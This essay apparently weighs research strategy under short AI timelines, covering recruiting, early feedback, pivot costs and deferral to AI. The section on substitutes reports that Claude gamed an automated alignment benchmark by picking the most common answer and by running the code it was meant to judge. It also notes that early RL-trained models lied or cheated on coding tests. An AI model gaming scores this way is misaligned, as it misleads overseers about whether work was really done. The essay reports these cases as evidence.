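Both sets of experiments tested situations very different from a researcher deciding whether to change careers. The boosts were donations, ratings and signatures, not finished work. Still, the experiments show that an outside sign of support can attract more support even when it carries no information about quality. The Kickstarter results also suggest that the first such sign matters most. A new group with no publications and no funder may gain a lot from its first paper or grant, whereas an established group's twentieth paper probably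 won't attract many people. In the break-even example, a year of direct work might attract well over 0.1 workers at first and fewer than 0.1 later.

### Ord's successful cases

Ord's examples of long projects support both options. Giving What We Can was a recruiting project from the start. It has more than 10,000 members, and Ord says they have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had by carrying on alone. The multiple depends on how much the members would have given anyway. For example, if each member gives as much as Ord does and a fifth of that giving is due to the organisation, the multiple is about 2,000.

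*The Precipice* was a finished piece of work that also recruited people. Ord wasn't sure he should write it, because he feared AGI was too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, and says many people working on the largest risks have told him it inspired them. If he had spent those years recruiting people one by one, he might have reached fewer, and there would have been no book for others to pass on.

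AI governance is harder to classify. A new field needs research to show that there is something to study, and people to do that research, so its founders had to both do research and recruit researchers. If the field had five people when Dafoe was trying to found it ten years ago and has 300 now, it grew by about 50% a year. Few fields could grow that fast once they were larger.

Ord picked all three cases after they had succeeded, so they can't show what an average attempt achieves. If one attempt in 50 does 100 times as much good as ordinary work and the others achieve nothing, the average attempt does only twice as much good. To estimate the average, someone would have to list the organisations, books and fields that people started in 2009 or 2016 and find out what became of each, including the forgotten ones.

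### Where do people go after training?

Training programmes provide more direct evidence on recruiting. One of the main programmes is MATS, a fellowship in which new researchers work on AI safety with experienced mentors. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, and the tenth ran in summer 2026.

The most detailed career results come from scholars who stayed on for an extension after the main programme in 2024. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months, another 22% were doing some related work, and 17% had no job in December 2024. A third of the scholars were doing independent research and 22% were taking PhDs, while only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to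 and succeeded.

These percentages are all close to multiples of one eighteenth, so they may describe only 18 people. The scholars had also been good enough and interested enough to stay for an extension, so an average fellow might do worse. But the first few months after a programme may be too early to judge a career.

The same scholars also produced results while they trained. Three quarters published something, such as a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference. One co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research. So a good training programme lets a group recruit and produce some research at the same time. That research offsets part of what the group spends on training, which raises the break-even hazard.

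*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier report from 2024, covers a wider group. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. A fifth described some other valuable outcome, including several who had started new research organisations. But a few alumni had joined teams that train new AI models, including the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the first and largest stage of a model's training. For people who believe that such work speeds up a dangerous technology, these recruits count against the programme.

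MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies from cohorts going back to the first. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the replies come mostly from engaged and successful alumni, and that their view of how much MATS helped them is subjective. Alumni who left the field after a disappointing year are less likely to reply.

#### How many would have joined anyway?

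The most important missing number is how many fellows would have entered AI safety without the programme. Suppose each cohort takes 50 worker-years (an invented figure) from mentors and staff who would otherwise do research. If 61% of 120 fellows go on to full-time safety work, that is 73 workers, so k, the number of workers gained per worker-year spent, is about 1.5. Recruiting would then beat direct work up to a hazard of about 52%. But if four out of five of those workers would have joined the field anyway, k falls to 0.3 and the break-even hazard to 20%, as in the original example. The employment rate is 61% in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one is true.

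A programme could estimate its effect on participants by comparing the later careers of applicants it only just accepted with those of applicants it only just rejected. MATS may now be better placed to do this because it first reviewed applications centrally for its 2026 summer cohort. Before that, each research stream chose its own fellows. Choosing at random among applicants near the cut-off would be even better.

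#### Is the field short of people or of places for them?

That 17% had no job in late 2024 suggests that some trained people couldn't find a position. An organisation that could employ them would have helped more than further recruiting. In this situation, starting a research group is direct work and also lets people recruited earlier use their training.

Funding has grown a lot since then. Grants are expected to triple in 2026, but the number of trained researchers can't plausibly triple too, because most people who will work that year had to start training before it began. Organisations are therefore more likely to be short of capable staff now than in 2024, although the shortage may be of experienced managers and founders more than of new graduates. A programme that trains people for last year's vacancies could still leave many of them without work.

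### How fast is too fast?

Ord worries that fast growth may add noise to a movement and change its core values. This is partly because faster growth raises the share of members who are new. If a movement grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, about 31% of its members have joined within the past two years. If it doubles every year, 75% have. If it triples, 89% have, and most conversations about the movement's purpose are then among recent members.

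Supervision also limits growth. A programme with 100 mentors for 120 fellows needs almost as many experienced researchers as new ones, at least part-time. If it doubled its intake without adding mentors, each fellow would get about half as much attention, and quality might fall. If the deadline is short, there would be no time to correct this.

Collapse is the most serious danger because it also destroys earlier growth. While a group is still recruiting, a faster plan is worthwhile only if it adds more to the yearly growth rate than to the yearly chance of collapse. Suppose a slow plan gives 20% growth with a 2% chance of collapse each year, and a fast plan gives 30% growth with a 15% chance. After ten years, the expected size is about 5.1 times the original under the slow plan and 2.7 times under the fast one. The chance that the movement has collapsed by then is 18% under the slow plan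 and 80% under the fast one.

With two years left, the fast plan is much less dangerous, because the group has only a 28% chance of collapsing before the deadline. But the slow plan still has a larger expected size, and under the fast plan the group would have to train most of its extra recruits in the final months. A group that expects an early deadline therefore gains little from rapid recruiting unless the new people can already do the work.

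## How much is early feedback worth?

A group that produces results early may discover that it is working on the wrong thing. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the most that someone should pay for information before making a choice. Early feedback has value only if it could change what the group does and enough time is left to act on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group can take either of two approaches, each equally likely to be the right one. A unit of work yields 1 on the right approach and 0.1 on the wrong one, so a group that guesses can expect 0.55 per unit. The group could instead start with a trial that takes 2 units of work, yields nothing itself, and lets the group pick the right approach 80% of the time. Each later unit would have an expected yield of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82.

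With 10 units of work before the deadline, the group has 8 left after the trial and can expect 6.56, compared with 5.5 for guessing. With 3 units, it has 1 left and can expect 0.82, compared with 1.65 for guessing. The two plans are equal when 0.82(N − 2) = 0.55N, so N is about 6 units.

A cheaper, less accurate trial can be better value. The last column shows one that costs half a unit and is right only 65% of the time.

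| Units before the deadline | Guess | 2-unit trial, 80% right | Half-unit trial, 65% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 3.28 | 3.77 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 6.56 | 6.51 |
| 30 | 16.50 | 22.96 | 20.21 |

If the group is already 80% sure of one approach, the 2-unit trial is a waste. Even if the trial favoured the other approach, the group would only be back at even odds, so no result would give it a reason to switch.

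When the deadline is unknown, the comparison depends on the hazard rate, h, instead of the number of units. If the group does one unit of work a year and h is constant, guessing yields 0.55/h and the longer trial yields 0.82 × exp(−2h)/h. The trial is better if h is below about 20% a year. It yields 36% more than guessing at Ord's 4.5% and 26% less at a constant 35%. These figures assume that the group can change approach without any loss.

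### What finished work can teach

The group may not need a separate trial. If it spends the first 2 units doing real work on one approach and learns just as much, it also produces 1.1 units of value on average. With 10 units, its total rises to 7.66, and it does better than guessing whenever any time is left afterwards. This supports what a reader told Ord in 2014, that concrete research teaches people things that planning doesn't.

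One reason is that other people can use finished work and find its limits. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that training a language model on stories about well-behaved AI made it choose good behaviour more often. Their models gave the better answer about 75% of the time after such stories and 60% after stories about badly behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published that March, describes a test of the method on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on 230,000 of the same documents, then gave it the mathematics and coding training that reasoning models receive. The stories still affected multiple-choice answers about similar situations, but the effect was smaller. They made no significant difference on average in more realistic tests where the model acted as an agent. These experiments were preliminary and used one set of documents, but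 Tice and colleagues could not have obtained the results by planning more.

Trying ideas also helps people tell good ones from bad ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. For deception, six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. If both comparisons used the same tests, the best human proposal was several times as good as the average one, and someone choosing between the proposals without testing them could easily have missed it.

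Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, but it could test and revise its methods, and it made more than 150 attempts in one run. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise anything after seeing a score. Part of Claude's advantage therefore probably came from feedback, although we can't tell from the experiment how much.

Practice also makes people faster. If labour per project fell by a fifth each time the number of finished projects doubled, the eighth project would take about half as much labour as the first. A group that plans for years and starts just before the deadline has little practice when it does its most important work.

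### When nobody can observe the real outcome

People who work on existential risk rely on substitutes for direct feedback, such as smaller disasters, simulated scenarios and tests on weaker AI systems, because no one would be left to learn from an existential catastrophe itself. In the same way, the town below the embankment can look for leaks when the river is moderately high.

A substitute can be badly misleading. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how humans might oversee AI smarter than they are. A weak model stood in for the humans and trained a stronger one. The training was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two researchers reached 23% after seven days. Nine copies of Claude in parallel reached 97% after five more days.

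Claude's best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, on tasks Claude hadn't seen while developing it. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. A group that had stopped at the 97% result would have missed this and thought the problem nearly solved. However, Anthropic tested only one idea on Sonnet 4, with a simple scoring method, so the result doesn't rule out success at that scale.

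Some of Claude's entries raised the score without doing the task. In one, Claude noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to pick that answer without consulting the weak one. In another, Claude ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. A funder who pays people for high scores should expect some of them to game the measure too.

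Repeating a test on a substitute system doesn't help if the results don't carry over to the real one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that whatever works on the substitute also works in reality, and that otherwise the result is no better than a coin toss. Even with unlimited tests, developers would then pick the right approach only 80% of the time. They could learn more from one test on a different kind of system than from a hundred more on the same one. A test also becomes less informative when developers keep adjusting a system until it passes, because the failures that remain are increasingly the ones the test can't detect.

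### Do experiments on present AI tell us about later systems?

The sharpest disagreement about substitutes concerns AI that could defeat humanity if its makers got its goals wrong. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning such a system and will probably fail because it can't learn from the failure.

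*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the same case about artificial superintelligence (ASI) using examples from other fields. NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months without gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates to correct mistakes, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so it could receive no more.

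In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Collier replies that the argument depends on present AI being so different from superintelligence that studying it teaches us nothing. If AI improves continuously, she argues, people can do useful work on existing systems and will have more than one attempt. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, and a reply to *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains why they might not. At some point AI becomes capable enough that failure kills the people who would have learned from it, so lessons from before that point have to hold after it, even if AI improves gradually.

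The two sides are closer on the value of experiments than this suggests. *Irretrievability* accepts that Mars Observer would have failed sooner if NASA had known less, and Collier doubts that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 will work on much more capable ones. Someone planning research needs to estimate how likely results are to carry over to more capable models, and in the example above that chance doesn't have to be high. Suppose the 2-unit trial uses present AI, and that its result is no better than a coin toss if it doesn't carry over. With 10 units before the deadline, the trial is worth running if its result has more than about a 51% chance of carrying over. With 30 units, a 15% chance is enough.

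The required chance that a result carries over is higher if old experience points to the *wrong* approach. France drew on its experience of the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. Germany then invaded through the forest where French planners had thought an attack would be slow. If a result that doesn't carry over points to the wrong approach, the chance has to be above about 75% in the 10-unit case.

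Anthropic's August experiment is the best recent evidence that results can carry over. Claude's methods still worked on tests it hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had used to develop them. A weaker Claude model also found a method that closed 65% of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released version. But Anthropic calls such tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use, and it didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect of the stories tended to disappear after that kind of training.

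*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the August results, covers only problems that public tests already measure, but new kinds of systems can bring new problems. *Alignment is not solved*, an optimistic essay from January 2026, describes how early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (rewards for successful answers) lied or cheated on coding tests. Developers could study these failures because the models weren't capable enough to do lasting harm. Progress also isn't steady. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer releases resisted harmful requests better than their predecessors in some model families and worse in others.

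People also disagree about what the general trend implies. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can still check current models' work by reading it, so they haven't yet had to oversee systems they can't understand. The evidence therefore supports using experiments on present AI to prepare for the next few generations of similar models, but it is much less informative about systems whose work nobody can check.

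Some people have already made large decisions based on this evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If they are right, early feedback has freed Garriga-Alonso to do something more useful, but if the test results are misleading, safety research has lost a worker it still needed.

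### What happens when funders demand results too soon?

A funder who wants early feedback may ask for results before they are reliable. Suppose the trial in the example is 80% reliable after 2 units but only 60% reliable after 1. With 10 units before the deadline, a group that decides after the first unit can expect 5.76, while one that waits for the second can expect 6.56. Early deadlines for results also discourage people from trying anything that will look like a failure at first.

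In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He had good evidence within four years and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, he would have lost his funding if the evidence had come too late.

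One success can't show whether patience is usually worthwhile. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of leading life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded one group for five years at a time, usually renewed the funding at least once, and let them change projects freely. The other group had won early-career prizes and relied largely on NIH grants, which typically lasted three years, paid for specified projects and were hard to renew after a failure.

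The main comparison set 69 Hughes scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995 against 348 prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes scientists before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Articles published | Estimated effect of Hughes funding | Approximate 95% interval |
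|---|---|---|
| All | +39% | +13% to +73% |
| Among the most cited 5% in the life sciences | +55% | +13% to +113% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +97% | +23% to +215% |

Hughes scientists also published about a third more articles that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect this if they were taking more risks, but it is harder to explain if the institute had simply picked better scientists.

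The funding wasn't assigned at random, so the study still can't rule out that the selection panel was good at spotting people about to make a breakthrough. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. All of them were exceptional researchers, so average ones might respond differently. Citations measure influence on other scientists, which is only a proxy for how much good the research does.

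Even with long-term funding, Hughes scientists received detailed advice from eminent reviewers and met each year to criticise one another's work. About 16% lost their funding at the first review and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second, but publication records clearly affected only the second decision. The scientists could therefore learn from early failures without being punished for them. Azoulay and colleagues can't separate the effect of this tolerance from the effects of the longer grants, the better advice or the extra money.

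The gains also took time. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. The chance that the deadline hasn't arrived after four and a half years is 82% at Ord's hazard rate, 54% at the 14% implied by Kokotajlo's March median, and 21% at 35%. Patience may bring gains sooner in AI research, because AI experiments can be much faster than experiments on mice (Claude tried more than 50 methods on the early Opus 4.8 in 60 hours). Even a funder who expects only two more years could give researchers frequent advice and let them abandon a failing project without losing their grant.

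## What does it cost to change direction?

The research group in the trial example switched to the better approach without losing anything. Real groups do lose something when they switch (the pivot cost), and if that loss is large enough, they do better to continue with a plan they wouldn't choose if they were starting today.

People who know one problem well are slower when they switch to another, and may never become as good at it. An organisation may also have the wrong staff for its new aim and have to retrain or replace them. Funders who trusted it to do the old work may doubt that it can do the new work. It produces little while it recruits and rewrites its plans.

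The effect of the lost months is the easiest part to calculate. If a group produces nothing for d years and the hazard rate h is constant, its expected working time before the deadline falls from 1/h years to exp(−hd)/h. The new work therefore has to be at least exp(hd) times as valuable per year as the old. If the change takes one year, the new work must be 5% more valuable at Ord's hazard rate of 4.5% a year, 15% more at 14%, and 42% more at 35%. If the staff are also permanently a fifth less productive at the new work, these figures rise to 31%, 44% and 77%. A lasting loss of skill this large therefore matters more than a lost year, unless the deadline is close.

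A gap in funding can do more damage than a slow start. Tham (2020) studied American laboratories that had to wait for the NIH to renew their grants. Over the two years around the delay, they cut monthly spending by more than 20% on average and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts came from pay, and laboratories with other grants cut pay less. A change of topic didn't cause these delays, but a funder who hesitates over a new plan could leave the same kind of gap.

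### Why keeping a choice open has value

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A *real option* is a similar right over a practical project, such as the chance to build a factory next year. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that this right is valuable when a decision is hard to undo, its results are uncertain, and the person deciding can wait for more information.

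In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $2,200 today, so building now gives an expected profit of $600. If the company instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is worth about $773 today, so waiting is better even though building now would make money on average.

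Waiting is less attractive if the opportunity might disappear. If there were more than about a 22% chance that a rival would take the market during the year, the company should build immediately. An approaching deadline has the same effect on a group that wants more information before committing.

### A specialised plan or a flexible one?

Hiring specialists for one deadline scenario is much like building the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised plan yields 10 if its scenario turns out to be true and 2 if it doesn't, while a flexible plan yields 7 either way. If the specialised plan's scenario has probability p and the group can't pivot, specialising has an expected yield of 10p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 7 when p is above 62.5%.

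Now suppose the group can change direction if the other scenario turns out to be true, and end up with v instead of 2. Specialising is then better if p is above (7 − v)/(10 − v).

| Yield in the other scenario (v) | Probability above which specialising is better |
|---|---|
| 2 (no pivot) | 62.5% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 | Specialising is never worse |

A group that loses little by changing direction can specialise on weaker evidence. At even odds, for example, a group that can't change direction should choose the flexible plan, but one that can recover 5 by doing so should specialise.

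If Delaney is right that early plans are easier to change than late ones, how much a group can recover also depends on which mistake it made. Suppose a group that prepared for an early deadline ends up with 5 if the deadline is late, while a group that prepared for a late deadline gets only 2 if the deadline is early. Preparing for the early deadline is then best if its probability is above 40%, preparing for the late one is best if that probability is below 37.5%, and the flexible plan is best in between. If neither group could change direction, the flexible plan would be best from 37.5% to 62.5%.

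These thresholds assume that the group finds out which scenario is true. If it notices in time only half the time, its average yield in the other scenario is 3.5 instead of 5, and the threshold for specialising rises to 54%. The group may also abandon a plan that was right. If it makes this mistake 40% of the time, and gets 5 each time, the threshold is 67% even if it never misses a real need to change, which is higher than for a group that can't pivot at all.

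### What happens to researchers who change topic?

The largest study of this question is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed about 26 million scientific papers and more than a million US patents. For each paper, they measured how far the author had pivoted by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited in recent work. The pivot was largest when the two sets had no journals in common. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

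About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots reached that group, compared with about 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and in patents, and it grew over five decades. It may arise because researchers tend to move when their work is already going badly. To limit this effect, Hill and colleagues also studied unexpected events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, and found substantial penalties there too.

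When the COVID-19 pandemic began, scientists from every field started to study it, and many moved a long way from their earlier work. Papers on COVID-19 were cited a lot overall, but the further a scientist had moved, the less impact their papers had. This is worrying for plans that rely on many experts switching to a risk once it becomes obvious. They may well switch, as they did in 2020, but most will be worse at the new work than the people already doing it.

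#### How much money does it take?

Hill's results describe people who changed direction, but Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what it takes to get scientists to change topic. He studied NIH grant competitions for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, each usually with $2–3 million to award. By comparing how much money was available, how closely the topic matched each scientist's earlier work, and who applied, he inferred how scientists weigh grant money against the trouble of changing topic.

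Myers (2019), summarizing his own results in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that getting a scientist to change their research by 30% takes roughly $4 million in expected funding. Scientists commonly make changes of this size, but that sum is more than the NIH sets aside for a whole competition. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a smaller change, of one standard deviation, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

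A topic's similarity to a scientist's past work had far more influence than money on whether they applied. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that ranking in the top 1% for similarity to the advertised topic had about 100 times the effect of ranking at the 80th percentile. A funder who wants work on a new problem should therefore look first for people whose current work is very close to it.

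Myers also examined what the grants achieved by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their work was closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. This is disappointing for most of science policy, but a funder who expects the deadline within five years needs the change to last only until then.

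Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The $4 million in grants also pays for research, so most of it isn't a loss to the funder.

#### Is it cheaper to move early in a career?

The penalty also appears among students, who have less skill to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that among people applying for a PhD in a new discipline, those who had moved further from their earlier one were less likely to win a place. Among those who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, which is the chance of graduating at any given point for a student who hasn't yet done so. The study found no reliable sign that these students made up for it with unusually influential publications.

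A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the admission penalty. The study suggests that selectors treated it as evidence of a serious interest in the field. An organisation entering policy work could get a similar benefit by first hiring someone officials already trust. But the data come from a single American institution. If its selectors were good at picking the students who would succeed after changing discipline, the penalty after enrolment is probably larger than estimated.

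#### How far do these findings apply to small organisations?

An organisation that changes direction has some advantages over an academic who does. It can hire people who already have the new skills, and its director can reassign staff without offering them large grants. The patent results suggest that the penalty also applies outside universities, but none of these studies measured what happens when a whole organisation changes its aim.

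Departures also do more damage to small organisations. If three people leave a team of eight because they joined for the old aim, the team loses more than a third of its labour, and perhaps the only person who understood some part of the work. In a university department of sixty, the remaining staff could cover most of the work of three people who left.

Here, as in the study of Hughes scientists, citations are only a proxy for reduced risk. In a very young field, the newcomer's disadvantage may also be small, because hardly anyone has much experience. The studies are therefore good evidence that a pivot usually carries a penalty, and that the penalty is larger for long moves than for short ones, but their percentages aren't reliable enough for a group to use in its own plans.

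### MIRI's move from research to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, made one of the largest changes of direction in AI safety. According to MIRI (2025), from 2000 to about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build AI smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It now mainly tries to warn the public and governments about the race to build such AI.

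MIRI wrote in its newsletter that it had grown increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. It kept some alignment research, though much less than before, and started new teams for communications and technical governance.

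One reader of the update wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to work that needs quite different skills. MIRI needed many new people, and spent 2024 hiring and training them. A member of the new communications team, commenting on a post by Roko on the EA Forum, wrote that making the shift was a large part of why MIRI looked quieter that year than in 2023.

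The most visible result was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller in 2025, about three years after the old focus ended. The chance that the deadline arrives during a three-year transition is 13% at Ord's hazard rate and 65% at a rate of 35% a year. The book's sales show that many people heard the warning, but not that governments are more likely to agree to a halt, which was the reason for the pivot.

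The effect on donors is also unclear. At the end of 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, together 57% of the goal. There is no recent fundraiser to compare this with, so we can't tell whether the pivot reduced support for MIRI or the goal was too high. MIRI could pay for the transition before it had anything new to show donors because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and had already scaled back its research.

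### 80,000 Hours' focus on AI

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible, changed less. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept covering many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on AI because AGI could plausibly arrive soon and people could still influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

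It stopped nearly all research on careers outside AI, set a very high bar for new articles and podcasts on other subjects, and did less to build the effective altruism community in general. It kept its old articles online, kept listing other jobs but with a higher bar, and went ahead with a general career guide that was almost ready to publish. Advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI, so their work changed less than the podcast, which had covered many topics.

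The change may have hurt people outside the organisation most. 80,000 Hours accepted that other problems would become more neglected and invited others to start new services, such as one for careers in nuclear security. It also called the change a bet that might not succeed. What it has published about the change so far doesn't show whether more people moved into useful AI jobs as a result, or how many would-be specialists in other risks went without advice.

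80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast later. Until January 2026, it wrote about AGI arriving by 2030. It now writes about AGI arriving within the next decade, and thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely than by 2030. It didn't reverse its strategy, which seems reasonable, because a delay of a few years gives an organisation that already considered AI the most important problem in 2016 little reason to change its mind. But the delay should affect its advice, because a student who may not have time for a PhD if AGI comes in 2029 does have time if it comes in 2034.

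### How can an organisation make a pivot cheaper?

General skills lose less of their value than specialized ones when someone changes direction. Binksmith, replying to readers for 80,000 Hours, expected its career guide and planning template to remain useful whichever problem a reader cares about. But a generalist gives up depth, so in the example above the flexible plan yields 7, while a specialist who guessed right would get 10.

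A group can also keep separate teams for separate scenarios. If half of the group in the example specialises in each scenario and nobody pivots, it gets 6 whatever happens, which is worse than the flexible plan. But if the half that guessed wrong can pivot and recover 5, the average is 7.5. This assumes that a half-sized team does half as much, and small teams often do worse than that. 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate partly because it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well. A separate organisation for AI careers would have protected 80,000 Hours' reputation as a general adviser in case AI progress stalls, but it would have needed its own managers, funding and audience.

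Reserves can cover the unproductive months, as MIRI's did, but that money could have paid for work earlier. Funders can also give money without tying it to a particular project. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it wanted to keep its flexibility and try unusual ideas, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. Donors who agree to this make it easier to change direction later, but they have less information for judging whether the change was a good idea.

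#### Review dates and triggers

An organisation can also decide in advance when it will reconsider its direction and what would make it change. 80,000 Hours said it would identify signs that its new plan was going wrong and revisit its priorities after 2025. A reader, untanglerfish, asked for something more specific and suggested a public commitment to return to a broader focus if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

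A public trigger makes it harder for an organisation to explain away bad news, and it reassures supporters who would prefer the old aim. But if progress merely slowed, an organisation relying on a benchmark with a 2030 date would wait years for an answer. Investment can also collapse for financial reasons while research continues, so an organisation that has promised to act on its trigger may change direction when it shouldn't. It would be safer to promise a serious review, with a published explanation if nothing changes. Reviews also take staff time, and staff who expect a new direction every few months may put off longer projects.

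### When is a new forecast a good enough reason?

Because switching takes time, a group should ignore many changes in the forecast. Suppose a group has funding for a fixed period and must spend it preparing for either an early or a late deadline. As before, its work yields 10 if it prepared for the right scenario and 2 otherwise. Let p now be the probability of the early deadline and c the share of the remaining period lost by switching. If the group is preparing for the early deadline, staying yields 2 + 8p and switching yields (1 − c)(10 − 8p). If switching took no time, the group should switch as soon as p fell below 50%.

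| Share of the period lost (c) | Switch from early to late if p falls below | Switch from late to early if p rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, such as six months out of ten years | 48% | 52% |
| 25%, such as six months out of two years | 39% | 61% |
| 50%, such as a year out of two | 25% | 75% |

Between the two thresholds, the group should continue what it is already doing. Dixit and Pindyck's argument widens this range, because a group that waits may learn that the new forecast was wrong and so avoid pivoting and then pivoting back. Waiting is a worse choice if the evidence is already strong and little time is left.

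The thresholds also help in choosing a trigger. Suppose a group gives the early deadline a 60% chance and would lose a quarter of its period by switching. If a missed benchmark is four times as likely when the deadline is late as when it is early, a miss lowers the probability of the early deadline from 60% to 27%, and the group should switch. If a miss is only one and a half times as likely, the probability falls to 50%, and the group should carry on.

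An organisation that changes direction with every new forecast can lose most of its working time. If it followed Kokotajlo's group to later dates in January 2026 and back to earlier ones in November, and lost six months each time, it would produce about four months of work in the sixteen months to May 2027. It would also have returned to its original direction, probably with fewer staff.

A field can change direction even if few of its workers switch. If half of them are preparing for an early deadline, the field grows by 25% in a year, and all the newcomers join that half, the split becomes 60 to 40 without anyone switching. But newcomers need training, so if the expected deadline suddenly moves much closer, only people already in the field can respond in time. Those whose current work is closest to what the early deadline requires can switch most easily.

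## What can be left for AI systems to do later?

A group can avoid some wasteful changes of direction by leaving work until AI systems can do it. Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, argues for this in *Which questions can’t we punt?* ("punt" means postpone), posted on the EA Forum on 23 February 2026. The essay is about strategy research, meaning research on what people should do about advanced AI. Lizka recommends a "just-in-time" approach, in which researchers work on questions that people have to settle soon and leave the rest for later.

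The argument starts from the premise that there are more open questions than today's researchers can answer. At some point AI will greatly increase the amount of strategy research, and more people will be paying attention too. An hour of research done today will add very little by then, unless it informs a decision that people make before that point or improves the later research. The essay suggests treating the early period as ending a month or two after research capacity reaches a hundred times its present level. Its rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years.

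Suppose ten researchers work on a question for five years, and capacity then jumps a hundredfold and stays there. The value that today's work loses depends on how long people can leave the question open after the jump. With logarithmic returns, an hour of today's work loses value as follows.

| Time between the jump and the decision | Total work by then, in researcher-years | Today's hour is worth less by a factor of |
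|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| Two months | 217 | 4.3 |
| One year | 1,050 | 21 |
| Five years | 5,050 | 101 |

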